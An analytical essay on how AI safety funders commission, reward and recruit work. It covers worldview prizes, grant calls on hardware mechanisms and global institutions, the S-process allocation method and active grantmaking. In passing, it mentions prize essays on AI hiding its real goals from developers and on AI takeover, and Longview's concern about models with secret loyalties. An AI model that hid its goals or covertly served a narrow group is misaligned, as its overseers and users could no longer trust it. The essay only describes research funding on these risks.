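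By June 2024, Karnofsky had several dozen case studies, which he called informative and helpful. He had paid for most of them, but some authors worked unpaid or adapted something they had written for another purpose. The public list has about 40 entries, on subjects ranging from international banking rules to doping controls in boxing and Apollo 11's precautions against possible life on the moon. Moritz von Knebel wrote six, on subjects as different as chemical plants and nuclear safeguards. Two people wrote separate studies of the US aviation regulator, although Karnofsky had planned to prevent duplication.

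At the lowest rate, 40 full-length studies would have cost $150,000, less than the usual minimum for one year of a single grant under the later governance call.

Commissioning studies was a cheap way to gather facts about other industries, but drawing lessons from them still depended on Karnofsky, who was busy. He had hoped to publish his reflections after reading all the studies, but it took him so long that he posted only the links. He appears not to have published any conclusions since. He may have used what he learned in private advice, but readers who want to know how costly a standard can be before companies refuse it have to compare the studies themselves.

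### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Karnofsky had raised the idea of prizes in his 2022 list. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) defines a challenge prize as a reward for whoever solves a problem first or most effectively, citing the 1714 Longitude Prize for navigation at sea as the famous example. A navigation method can be checked against a ship's true position. The FTX Future Fund had no comparable test when, in September 2022, it offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would change its beliefs about AI.

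Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, wrote that their concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", or that they might be worrying too little or about the wrong parts of the problem. They thought better answers could change how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and they wanted a bold test of prizes as a method of philanthropy. They offered prizes for changing their estimates of three probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

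| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

An entry that moved none of these probabilities could still win $200,000 as the new standard reference or the standard critique, and smaller prizes of $50,000 and $15,000 were also available. The starting probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who led the contest and described them as fair betting odds. Staff would choose the winners, and a panel of superforecasters, people with good records of predicting near-term events, would look for deserving entries that staff had passed over.

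Beckstead asked readers to predict what might go wrong. One said he had begun an entry but couldn't tell what to argue against, because he didn't know which of the fund's beliefs produced its estimate. Another pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already commissioned expert reviews of reports Beckstead relied on, and that several critical reviews hadn't visibly changed anyone's mind. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, replied that he had answered every review and that the reviewers were more positive than the quotations suggested. Other readers thought three months was too short to develop an argument and so suited people who already had one.

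The choice of questions also ruled out some serious challenges. Someone might accept all three probabilities and still think that money can do little to reduce the risk, or that another danger deserves the money more. Neither argument would change any number in the table, though either could affect the fund's spending as much as a new date for AGI.

The Future Fund's team resigned in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) asked whether another funder would step in. He had spent a couple of weeks researching an entry and had planned to spend another five. Eight days later, Schukraft (2022) announced a smaller replacement in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, partly so that entrants' work wouldn't be wasted.

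### The 2023 contest and its result

Open Philanthropy (2023) kept two of the questions: the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. It offered $225,000 in six prizes. The judges were its own staff members, whose estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and 5% to 50% on the second. It withheld their names so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to one judge's beliefs. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for 67% of the decision, and clarifying the underlying concepts for 33%.

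There were 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed these winners:

| Prize | Winner | Subject of the essay |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead |
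| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to hide its real goals from its developers by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | How likely an AI takeover looks when compared with broader classes of events |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people probably won't threaten humanity's existence |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | How uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe affects the overall risk |

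Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Nobody had entered the tournament in the contest, Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it before, and the researchers had started work before either contest existed.

When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't say the winning entries had collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed any judge's estimate, which was the main criterion, but got no public answer, so one judge may have changed her mind a good deal while the average hardly moved.

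Zvi Mowshowitz expected most of the effort to go to waste, because the judges hadn't said which arguments they found convincing and which merely clear. He had published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets but hadn't thought of entering it. Another reader said it was obvious that investors weren't expecting AGI, while a third thought it useful to test even obvious claims against precise predictions. Without the judges' reasons, these readers could argue about whether the essays were good, but not about what had persuaded the funder.

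### Who pays when the work fails

Suppose a funder wants an answer that takes 50 hours to produce, and any one researcher has a 20% chance of producing something useful. If ten people work on it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

If the funder commissions all ten at $75 an hour, it pays $37,500 whatever they produce. Ten grants of the same size also cost $37,500, but the grantees may change the question as they learn more. If half of the useful results answer some other question, each grantee has a 10% chance of answering the original one, and the chance that at least one does falls to 65%, although the other results may be worth having too. If the funder instead offers a $20,000 prize for the best useful entry, it pays only when somebody succeeds, for an average cost of $17,900.

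| | Ten commissions | Ten grants | One prize, ten entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's average cost | $37,500 | $37,500 | $17,900 |
| Chance of an answer to the funder's question | 89% | 65% | 89% |
| Average value of unpaid work | $0 | $0 | $19,600 |

The prize looks like a bargain for the funder because the entrants do $19,600 worth of unpaid work. Each has about a 9% chance of winning, and their average pay is about $36 an hour. The example leaves out the cost of designing and running the prize. *Rising to the challenge*, by Brown, Gould and Stott, notes that funders usually bear this cost even though they pay no cash until they make the award. It adds that a funder may get more results than it pays for, as Open Philanthropy did with the 129 entries that won nothing.

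Open Philanthropy took on more of the risk than the funder in this example, since it promised six prizes however little the judges learned. But if the average entry took 50 hours, the prize money came to $33 for each hour worked by all entrants, and it all went to six winners. People with savings or a salary can accept those odds more easily than people without. *Who wins?* (2021), a study of prizes in poor countries, found that innovators often need other support before they can take part at all. The FTX entrants also faced the risk that the sponsor would go bankrupt, which was unrelated to the quality of their arguments.

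### Money or argument

A prize for the best argument uses money to attract people to a question, but argument decides the result if the judges are fair. A Rethink Priorities review commissioned by Open Philanthropy uses the term "inducement prize" for one with criteria set in advance to encourage work towards a particular goal. One FTX entrant wrote under Schukraft's announcement that he would almost certainly not have written his entry without a financial incentive, and that he would otherwise have spent the time on work unrelated to AI. Another intended to finish his essay with or without a prize, though he thought the money would help him direct his effort. One sceptic doubted that such contests add much good work overall, and two entrants' accounts are not enough evidence to settle the question.

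Prize money can also influence what entrants conclude. Under the FTX rules, an entrant who argued that Beckstead's 15% was about right could win $200,000 for writing a new standard reference, while one who persuaded him that the true figure was 2% could win $1.5 million. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that this might encourage people to disagree with them, but thought it was hard to avoid because they wanted information that would change their decisions. Open Philanthropy's rules created a weaker incentive to disagree, since an essay could also score by clarifying a concept.

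Grants may instead encourage applicants to argue from the funder's premises. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that two of its reports represented its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. He understood that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should address those premises if it wanted funding, but he thought both reports badly underestimated the danger. In the replies, Owen Cotton-Barratt described the reports as earnest attempts to reason in public, and William MacAskill remembered people close to Open Philanthropy generally expecting AGI sooner than its report's forecast. These replies cast doubt on how uniform the funder's views were. Neither described what staff had told Yudkowsky, so they don't settle whether applicants had to argue from those premises.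 The worldview contests invited people to attack the premises, and under the rules an essay arguing that the danger was much greater could have won as easily as one arguing that it was smaller.

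## What other funders have asked for

Entrants in the worldview contests could attack Open Philanthropy's premises, but Open Philanthropy still chose the questions. Researchers with other questions need another funder, and the field has had one since its early days. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then announced a $10 million gift to the institute for research. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute offered $6 million of this through a request for proposals and published a document on research priorities with it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, told readers they could propose projects in public policy, law, ethics or economics as well as computer science. The institute wouldn't fund research aimed at making AI more capable.

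The Future of Life Institute asked narrower questions in 2024. Applicants to its *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI* had to explain how the world could stay stable with no project to build AGI, one, or several. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million for ways to stop AI from concentrating wealth, information and political authority.

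Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has put out calls on two subjects. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* was for technical work on chips that can help enforce rules about AI. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, was for work to prevent a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else.

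Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs the selection and publishes recommendations. He paid for a round on one kind of chip technology, described in the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), and for much broader rounds, such as the one in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

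The table compares these calls with Coefficient Giving's June 2026 call on health and wellbeing. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Call | Year | Sum offered | Question | Work excluded | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, first call | 2015 | $6 million | How can AI be made robust and beneficial? | Making AI more capable | — |
| Future of Life Institute, global institutions | 2024 | $15,000 per grant | What would keep the world stable with no, one or several AGI projects? | Applicants without a non-profit to receive the money | 16, shared with a companion call |
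| Future of Life Institute, concentration of power | 2024 | Up to $4 million | How can society stop AI from concentrating power? | Work that dismisses AI's progress or the need for safety | 13 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, flexHEGs | 2024 | $1–4 million | Can this kind of chip technology work? | Work on other subjects | $4.1 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, general round | 2025 | $10–20 million | What will help humanity survive and flourish? | — | $34.33 million, to nearly 90 recipients |
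| Survival and Flourishing Fund, general and themed rounds | 2026 | $20–40 million | The same, plus climate, animal welfare and human enhancement | Individuals without a sponsoring organisation | Planned for autumn 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy, hardware | — | $2–10 million | How can hardware verify what people do with AI? | — | — |
| Longview Philanthropy, extreme power concentration | 2026 | Typically $100,000–2 million a year per grant | How could AI give a few people lasting control, and what would prevent it? | Partisan work | — |
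| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing | 2026 | $10–30 million | What will transformative AI do to health and wellbeing? | New AI tools for particular health problems | — |

### Chips that enforce rules

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip, or of the case around it, that lets someone check or limit what the chip does. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* points to similar features already in iPhones, which Apple builds to refuse apps from outside its own store, and in graphics chips on which Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining to keep enough available for gamers.

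Longview's examples include location verification and bandwidth limiters. To verify a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to another continent can't reply in time. A bandwidth limiter slows the exchange of data between chips. This would make it harder to combine thousands of them to train a very large model, but each chip could still do smaller jobs.

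Longview also wanted tamper-resistant enclosures that people could fit to existing equipment, and security testers to try to break the mechanisms. One use it had in mind was verifying a possible treaty between the United States and China to avoid an AI arms race. Each country would need to check that the other was complying, but neither would want inspectors reading its models. A chip might be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, to confirm that its owner had kept to a limit.

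The 2024 round that Tallinn funded was narrower. It focused on the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would let the parties to an agreement change the rules a chip enforces after it has left the factory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund urged applicants to read at least a memo on the idea, and ideally a longer report, before applying. It had expected to distribute $1–4 million. The total came to $4.1 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

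By naming the mechanism, both funders had already decided whether success would do good or harm, the question that held Muehlhauser back in 2020. They left applicants to find out whether engineers could build it, which is much easier to judge because researchers can test a prototype and try to break into it. But a government might misuse even a device that resists tampering, so someone who suspects that powerful states would use these chips to coerce weaker ones has no obvious project to propose. A researcher who would rather check compliance with a treaty by measuring electricity use or sending inspectors would also have to apply elsewhere.

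Longview's call also covered flexHEGs and included the idea of a dedicated research organisation to build them. Two funders choosing the same design is some evidence that it is promising, but both announcements refer readers to research from RAND and the Center for a New American Security, so the funders may have agreed because they read the same few reports.

### Designing a world institution

The Future of Life Institute left the mechanism open in its call on global institutions. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, a much higher bar than the FTX Future Fund's. Most applicants were to choose one of three futures, design an institution for it, and argue that humanity would be safe there. The Future of Life Institute suggested problems for each:

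- With no AGI projects, how would anyone know that nobody was cheating, and how would they judge whether further progress was worth the risk?
- With one, who would decide what it develops, how would the benefits reach people outside it, and what would persuade the major states that they weren't giving up too much sovereignty?
- With several, how should countries share votes, and should Vanuatu's count for as much as Japan's?

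Applicants could also propose an institution that would cope with a changing number of projects. A lawyer might draft a treaty, for example, and an economist might model the incentive to break it. Outside reviewers judged the applicant's track record, the originality of the idea, what it might add to knowledge about coordination, and how convincingly it dealt with the full range of risks.

Applications closed on 1 April 2024, the institute promised decisions by late May, and finished papers were due on 13 September. Each successful applicant was to design an institution that could restrain the most powerful countries in the world, and got $15,000 to spend at their own discretion. At the $75 an hour that Karnofsky offered for his case studies, that would cover 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

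According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI announces 16 grants for problem-solving AI* (2024), the call and a companion call on the UN's development goals drew 130 entrants from 39 countries. The 16 winners received $240,000 in total, less than 6% of what Tallinn's round gave to flexHEGs.

A small grant with few conditions can reach people who would never get through a long investigation. But it can't pay for an assistant or replace a salary for long, so it suits academics who can fit the work around a job. The results are also hard to compare, because no experiment will show whether one winner's ban is better than another's shared global laboratory, and the winners may disagree about what a good future is.

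The institute was open to different methods but had firmer views on the premise. It cited its director, Anthony Aguirre, who argues that nobody should build AGI unless there is a way to make it safe. The institute explained that people assume trustworthy global governance can't work when they have no clear account of how it could, and it hoped they were wrong. A proposal to show that such governance can't work might have led to a useful finding, but it would have fit the call poorly.

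### How Tallinn's money finds its recipients

Tallinn publishes a list of priorities to guide applicants and evaluators. Some would restrict AI through data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labels, veto committees and off-switches. Others are constructive, such as using AI to assist human intelligence or improve healthcare, writing safety specifications, and building controls into hardware. Liability, off-switches and hardware controls were also among Muehlhauser's twelve ideas. The restrictions would differ greatly in strength. Labels inform the public without stopping a company from doing anything, and a veto committee can do little if the company chooses its members.

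The priorities don't decide who gets a grant. For that, Tallinn uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", which he developed with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains. It works roughly like this:

1. An organisation fills in a form, which also requests a "speculation grant". This is an early payment that trusted individuals, chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, can approve before the main round.
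2. Recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, every recommender enters a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more.
3. The recommenders meet to discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn enters curves for the recommenders themselves, which help determine how much money each one directs.
5. Software turns the curves into amounts. In 2021, a simulated version of each recommender took turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant that person valued most at that point, until the money ran out.
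6. Tallinn makes any final changes.

Taking turns matters because a committee that averaged its members' opinions would choose differently. In this invented example, two recommenders each direct $200,000, in steps of $100,000. The figures show how many units of good each recommender expects from the first and second $100,000 given to each applicant.

| Applicant | First recommender | Second recommender | Average |
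|---|---|---|---|
| Chip laboratory | 10, then 8 | 0, then 0 | 5, then 4 |
| Legal clinic | 0, then 0 | 10, then 8 | 5, then 4 |
| Think tank | 7, then 5 | 7, then 5 | 7, then 5 |

When they take turns, the first recommender gives both her payments to the laboratory and the second gives both of his to the clinic. The think tank gets nothing, although both rate it highly. If the software instead divided the whole $400,000 according to the average, the think tank would get $200,000, and the laboratory and the clinic would get $100,000 each.

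In 2025 the fund used both methods. Alongside twelve human recommenders, it created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that allocated money according to the average of their curves. GovAI got nothing from the six people on the Main Track but $431,000 from the synthetic recommender, more than half of its $756,000 total. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from three people on another track and nothing from the synthetic recommender. Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, and under the 2021 rules recommenders couldn't fund an organisation if they had a conflict of interest. The amounts fit the pattern in the example, with GovAI as the think tank and MIRI as the laboratory.

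This procedure lets an unusual project get funded with one enthusiastic supporter. It protects less well against a project that might do harm, because the other recommenders can argue against the project but can't outvote its supporter, though Tallinn can still refuse to pay.

The people who approve speculation grants may have more influence than the procedure suggests. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant, so applicants without one will rarely reach the recommenders. A speculation grant can also be larger than the amount the recommenders later settle on. The Secure AI Project, for instance, had a speculation grant of $520,000 and a final recommendation of $383,000.

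In 2024, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to broaden its subjects by adding *Freedom and Fairness Tracks*, each with its own recommenders. The Freedom Track is about avoiding concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track is about using AI to empower the disempowered. In 2025, the three Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, against a planned $2–4 million, but much of it went to general AI safety organisations. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from all the recommenders together. Choosing recommenders who care about freedom doesn't guarantee grants for work on freedom, especially when they may fund any application in the round. The three Fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million that year, slightly under their planned range.

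For 2026, the fund set aside $2–4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Each theme had its own recommenders, who could fund only work on that theme. The organisers wanted to support work that earlier rounds might have missed.

Almost every published award in 2025 was general support for an organisation, team or researcher, which leaves recipients free to choose their own questions. But about $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which recipients can claim only if other donors give too. Most of GovAI's and MIRI's money was in matching pledges, so their budgets depended partly on donors outside the S-process.

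### What AI will do to health and wellbeing

The other calls are mostly about who controls AI and how to restrain them. In its June 2026 call, Coefficient Giving asked how people will live if AI transforms the world, especially people in poorer countries. Many of the projects it invited would not have fit its 2024 governance call.

The notice that Arizona State University sent its researchers stresses that this was not an "AI for good" programme, so a team that wanted to build an app to diagnose tuberculosis would have been ineligible. The topics included regulation, clinical trials and the data systems needed to get new treatments to underserved people. A proposal to study whether a country's drug regulator could cope with a sudden increase in AI-designed medicines would therefore have had a good case. Other topics were how poorer countries might adapt when AI disrupts their labour markets,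 and how global health funders should change their priorities.

That last topic involves the kind of comparison found in Open Philanthropy's 2017 list. Suppose a donor can either build clinics that will save lives steadily for 30 years or buy medicines that will save fewer lives but save them now. AI could make the clinics less valuable by bringing cheap cures within ten years, or by causing a collapse in government revenue that leaves nobody to staff them. Someone could work on this problem without deciding how likely AI is to escape human control.

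Grants could range from under $100,000 to over $1 million. Individuals, universities, think tanks and some companies could apply until 21 August. The smallest grants would have been well below the governance call's usual minimum, which had been such a problem for the invented scholar Helen Pryce.

### Agreement and conflict

These funders overlap most on concentration of power, although they divide the subject differently. The Future of Life Institute interpreted it broadly, inviting work on publicly controlled AI, income redistribution and AI assistants loyal to their users. Its 13 awards included investigative journalism by CalMatters and The Markup, and a study of how antitrust agencies should weigh national security. The institute also funded the Center for AI Safety to create its own call for proposals, on safeguards that people can't easily remove from open models.

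Longview wanted proposals on extreme concentration of power caused by AI rather than on existing inequalities. One of its twelve areas is the risk of secret loyalties, where a model that millions of people use covertly serves one person or a small group. Another is how to make AI agents follow the law. For example, a government's AI might receive an order that looks valid but would probably be struck down in court. If the AI refuses, it takes over part of the judge's job, and if it obeys, it has replaced a human official who might have objected. These questions would suit a legal scholar, and Longview offered to pay for time off teaching so academics could redirect their research to the problem. In the terms used earlier, this is an open inducement, although an academic already persuaded by the arguments could accept it too.

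Longview's five grant criteria match the first five in the 2024 governance call, in the same order. An applicant who failed under the governance call because she couldn't connect her work to a large risk would therefore have had the same problem at Longview, though the risk was different.

The funders also support some of the same organisations. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which also had general support from Open Philanthropy. GovAI also received money from both. An institute with several funders can more easily refuse a question it dislikes, but new funders add less variety when they choose institutes that others already support.

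The sharpest conflict is between two calls from the Future of Life Institute. One asked for designs for a global body that could stop every unauthorised AGI project, or run the only one. Such a body would have enormous power, which the other call was meant to prevent. The institute recognised this, and asked designers of a single project how to centralise power without corruption. Longview faced a similar problem with measures to detect secret loyalties in AI models, and warned applicants that states could misuse these measures to control how developers train models.

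The funders also differ on computing power. Longview Philanthropy favours ambitious construction of data centres in allied democracies, so that no single country dominates and the democracies stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and certification of data centres. A government could build more centres and certify all of them, but it would find it harder to race ahead of China while asking China to accept limits. Longview's hardware call was meant partly to make an agreement on such limits possible. Longview could reasonably fund both approaches because it doesn't know whether an agreement will come, but some of the grants may then make others less useful.

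### Questions without a call

Most of these calls assume that AI will become far more powerful. Longview told applicants not to fixate on the abilities of mid-2026 systems, and the Future of Life Institute warned applicants writing about power not to dismiss AI's rapid progress. No funder in the table specifically asked how to govern AI if progress stalls and it remains a useful but ordinary technology. Governments would still have to decide what to do with rules and agencies designed for much more dangerous AI.

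Other funders, such as the European AI & Society Fund, cover some of these subjects. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year programme on the arts, work, democracy, education and security, run by ten American foundations. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness recommenders directed $170,000 in general support to the Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. A grant like that might have let Pryce keep her study of hiring software.

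These funders' lists of topics also omit two questions. The first is whether the AI laws already in force have worked. Applicants could propose new statutes, treaties, taxes and company policies, but no funder offered money specifically to study, for example, whether an existing reporting rule had led companies to report more incidents. The second is how to lift controls that are no longer needed. A treaty enforced through chips could outlast the danger that justified it, and officials running a global institution would have reasons to keep it going.

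Several of these calls are also a poor fit for long investigations. Longview wanted useful results in months rather than years, although it would consider longer projects. After its funding decisions, the Future of Life Institute gave designers of global institutions less than four months to do the work. A researcher whose question needs several years would do better to join an organisation with general support and persuade its director that the question is worth the time.

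## Recruiting founders for projects the funder has chosen

When no organisation exists to do the work a funder wants and no one applies to do it, the funder can look for someone to start one. Luke Muehlhauser's governance team at Coefficient Giving had done this several times by December 2025, when he described the method in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. He called it active grantmaking. It takes much more staff time than passive grantmaking, in which staff judge the renewals and applications that arrive.

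### How a gap becomes an organisation

Active grantmaking starts with something the funder thinks should exist but doesn't. One of Muehlhauser's examples was router software that would help AI companies notice and block attempts to copy a model's weights out of their systems. Suppose a grantmaker wants to turn this into a project. A terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. If software limited the traffic leaving the machines that store the weights to one megabit per second, copying them would take about three months, giving the company far longer to catch the theft. The grantmaker sketches an organisation of six engineers to write and test this software.

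Next the grantmaker needs a founder. A recruiter asks security specialists for names and reaches Tomas Lind, an invented network engineer who has never applied for a grant or thought much about AI. She has to convince him that stolen models are a serious danger. She also has to offer him a good salary and enough money to hire people, or he won't leave his job. Lind doubts that AI companies would let a newcomer's software near their models, so he wants to develop it with a router manufacturer he used to work for. She agrees to change the project, since his version would fill the same gap.

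Muehlhauser treated this adaptation as part of the method, with each project "reshaped around their strengths and strategic perspectives". Lind has more freedom than Helen Pryce, the invented scholar of hiring software, who had to change her study to suit the funder. He can change the funder's project and decide how to prevent theft, but the grantmaker had already chosen theft as the problem to work on.

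Recruitment also combines persuasion with financial incentives. Lind may come to fully believe the argument about stolen models, but he couldn't act on it without the salary.

### Many applications, but few for the gaps

Muehlhauser's reason for recruiting founders was that he and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. He gave these examples and said there were many more:

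- policy work and advocacy in important countries that the field has neglected
- better model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave
- information security, including the router software and a way to build and run frontier models almost entirely inside protected hardware
- tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use
- ways for companies and countries to defuse a crisis, along the lines of Catalink, a project on emergency communications between nuclear powers
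- a sturdier system for tracking and reporting AI incidents
- technology to verify international AI treaties

By then the governance call had been open for more than 16 months and had invited work on most of these subjects, including protecting model weights and checking that agreements are kept. Applications had overwhelmed the staff within three months, so the call attracted plenty of people, but few who could fill these gaps to the staff's satisfaction.

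The terms of the call may be part of the explanation. Staff preferred researchers at established institutions, discouraged new organisations with broad aims, and usually kept first grants to $2 million a year or less. An engineer who could rebuild an AI company's computing systems might reasonably have concluded that the money was for think tanks. Or she might never have seen the call, because engineers at cloud companies don't generally read a discussion site for effective altruists. Muehlhauser didn't discuss these possibilities. Outsiders can't test his account of the applications because the rejected ones are private.

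A member of staff explained in May 2026 that Coefficient Giving had closed the call in January to make time for active grantmaking, and would rather have had enough people to do both. If it takes 50 hours to investigate an application and 400 to create an organisation (both figures are invented), the team gives up eight investigations for each organisation it creates. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the eight applications would have covered familiar ground or included an excellent idea that nobody on the team had thought of.

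Other funders continued to issue open calls. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures issued one on middle powers, which covers the first gap on Muehlhauser's list. They suggested that these countries could evaluate models independently or verify an agreement as neutral parties. They planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million and hoped to reply to applicants within four weeks.

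### From questions to organisations

Julian Hazell, who had announced the governance call, published his own list in 2025 as *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*. He stressed that the choices were his and not Open Philanthropy's. After two years of making grants, he had no spreadsheet that could estimate how much a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and wouldn't have trusted one, so he relied on his intuitions. He wanted people to create:

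1. a course to teach experienced security engineers about threats to advanced AI
2. a research organisation for technical AI governance
3. an organisation that investigates misbehaviour by AI agents already in use
4. a communications firm for AI safety organisations
5. an independent monitor of what leading AI companies do about safety
6. "living literature reviews", which an expert keeps up to date
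7. a detailed plan for spending $10 billion on making AI safe and society more resilient
8. open and demonstrably unbiased AI tools for checking facts
9. AI systems that audit companies' compliance with safety procedures
10. a tracker of AI's effects on the economy

For each project, he described what a founder might do in the first few months. Someone starting the communications firm would talk to potential clients about what they need, and someone starting a literature review would pick a topic and write introductory articles. A researcher can quickly tell from these descriptions whether she would like the job, which was much harder with Karnofsky's questions.

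The table sets some of these projects, and some that Coefficient Giving's staff named in December 2025 and May 2026, beside the earlier documents.

| Subject | Karnofsky's question, 2022 | Governance call, 2024 | Project that staff wanted, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | What should a company do when it is close to transformative AI? | Practices that companies could adopt or governments could require | A credible scorecard of AI companies |
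| Rival countries | How much does it matter which country develops transformative AI first? | Ways for rivals to check that each is keeping an agreement | Technology to verify a treaty, and channels for calming a crisis |
| AI with the wrong goals | How hard will alignment be, and which experiments would show it? | Analysis of what could go wrong | Investigations of AI agents in everyday use |
| Pace of change | How quickly will AI go from modest usefulness to transforming the world? | The same question, as strategic analysis | A tracker of AI's effects on firms and workers |
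| Large sums | What result would deserve a $1 billion prize? | — | A plan ready to absorb $10 billion |

Karnofsky's questions left open what a funder should do. A good answer about rival countries might have led Open Philanthropy to promote a treaty, or to help one side win. Anyone who founds an organisation to verify treaties has already assumed that treaties are worth having. Several of the newer projects would still produce research, and a tracker with quarterly figures may be a better guide to the pace of change than a single long report. But neither Muehlhauser nor Hazell listed a project on how to compare possible long-run futures, or on what a realistic best case would look like. It is hard to build an organisation with a budget and a product around either question.

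Coefficient Giving now does more of its strategy work internally. In 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, Claire Zabel launched a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The member of staff who wrote in May 2026 expected new grantmakers on their team to spend most of their time creating organisations and developing strategy for areas such as information security and the character of AI models. Doing this work internally avoids the difficulty Muehlhauser had in 2021, when he couldn't define research projects for people who didn't share his outlook. But it also gives outsiders fewer chances to correct the strategy before someone builds an organisation on it.

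Readers of Hazell's list knew of existing work similar to some of his ideas. One named AI Lab Watch, AI Safety Claims Analysis, the Midas Project and SaferAI as organisations or projects that examine AI companies' conduct. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two of the four. The following May, Coefficient Giving's staff still listed a "high-credibility" scorecard as missing, so they evidently thought none of the existing projects was enough. They didn't explain what those projects lacked, or why funding a new organisation would be better than giving Stein-Perlman a larger budget.

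### Too few people to give the money away

The May 2026 post advertised jobs for grantmakers. Its author estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer, that money would usually stay unspent for another year. The team had often hired fewer people than it planned, and this time it extended the deadline because too few had applied.

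These figures help explain why small research grants are hard to justify. A grantmaker who moves $30 million in 1,800 working hours averages almost $17,000 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour investigation has to lead to a grant of about $670,000, and the $140,000 that Pryce first wanted would justify only about eight hours of work. Active grantmaking takes far more hours per dollar, so it makes sense only for projects that are very large or that staff think are unusually valuable.

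One commenter, who had sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that a shortage of grantmakers explained the unspent money. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including METR, which measures what AI models can do, and MATS, which trains safety researchers. The fund hires people like him for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars partly by common sense. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or it does harm and the fund should stop.

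The author of the post declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still lack money:

- It may be trying to find other funders, whose money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient Giving currently requires.
- It may have found a use for more money only recently, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
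- It may be waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion.

More grantmakers would shorten the wait and allow more frequent reviews. They wouldn't help an organisation that wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, or one whose extra spending wouldn't do enough good to meet the funder's standard. So the reply only partly supports the claim of a shortage. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

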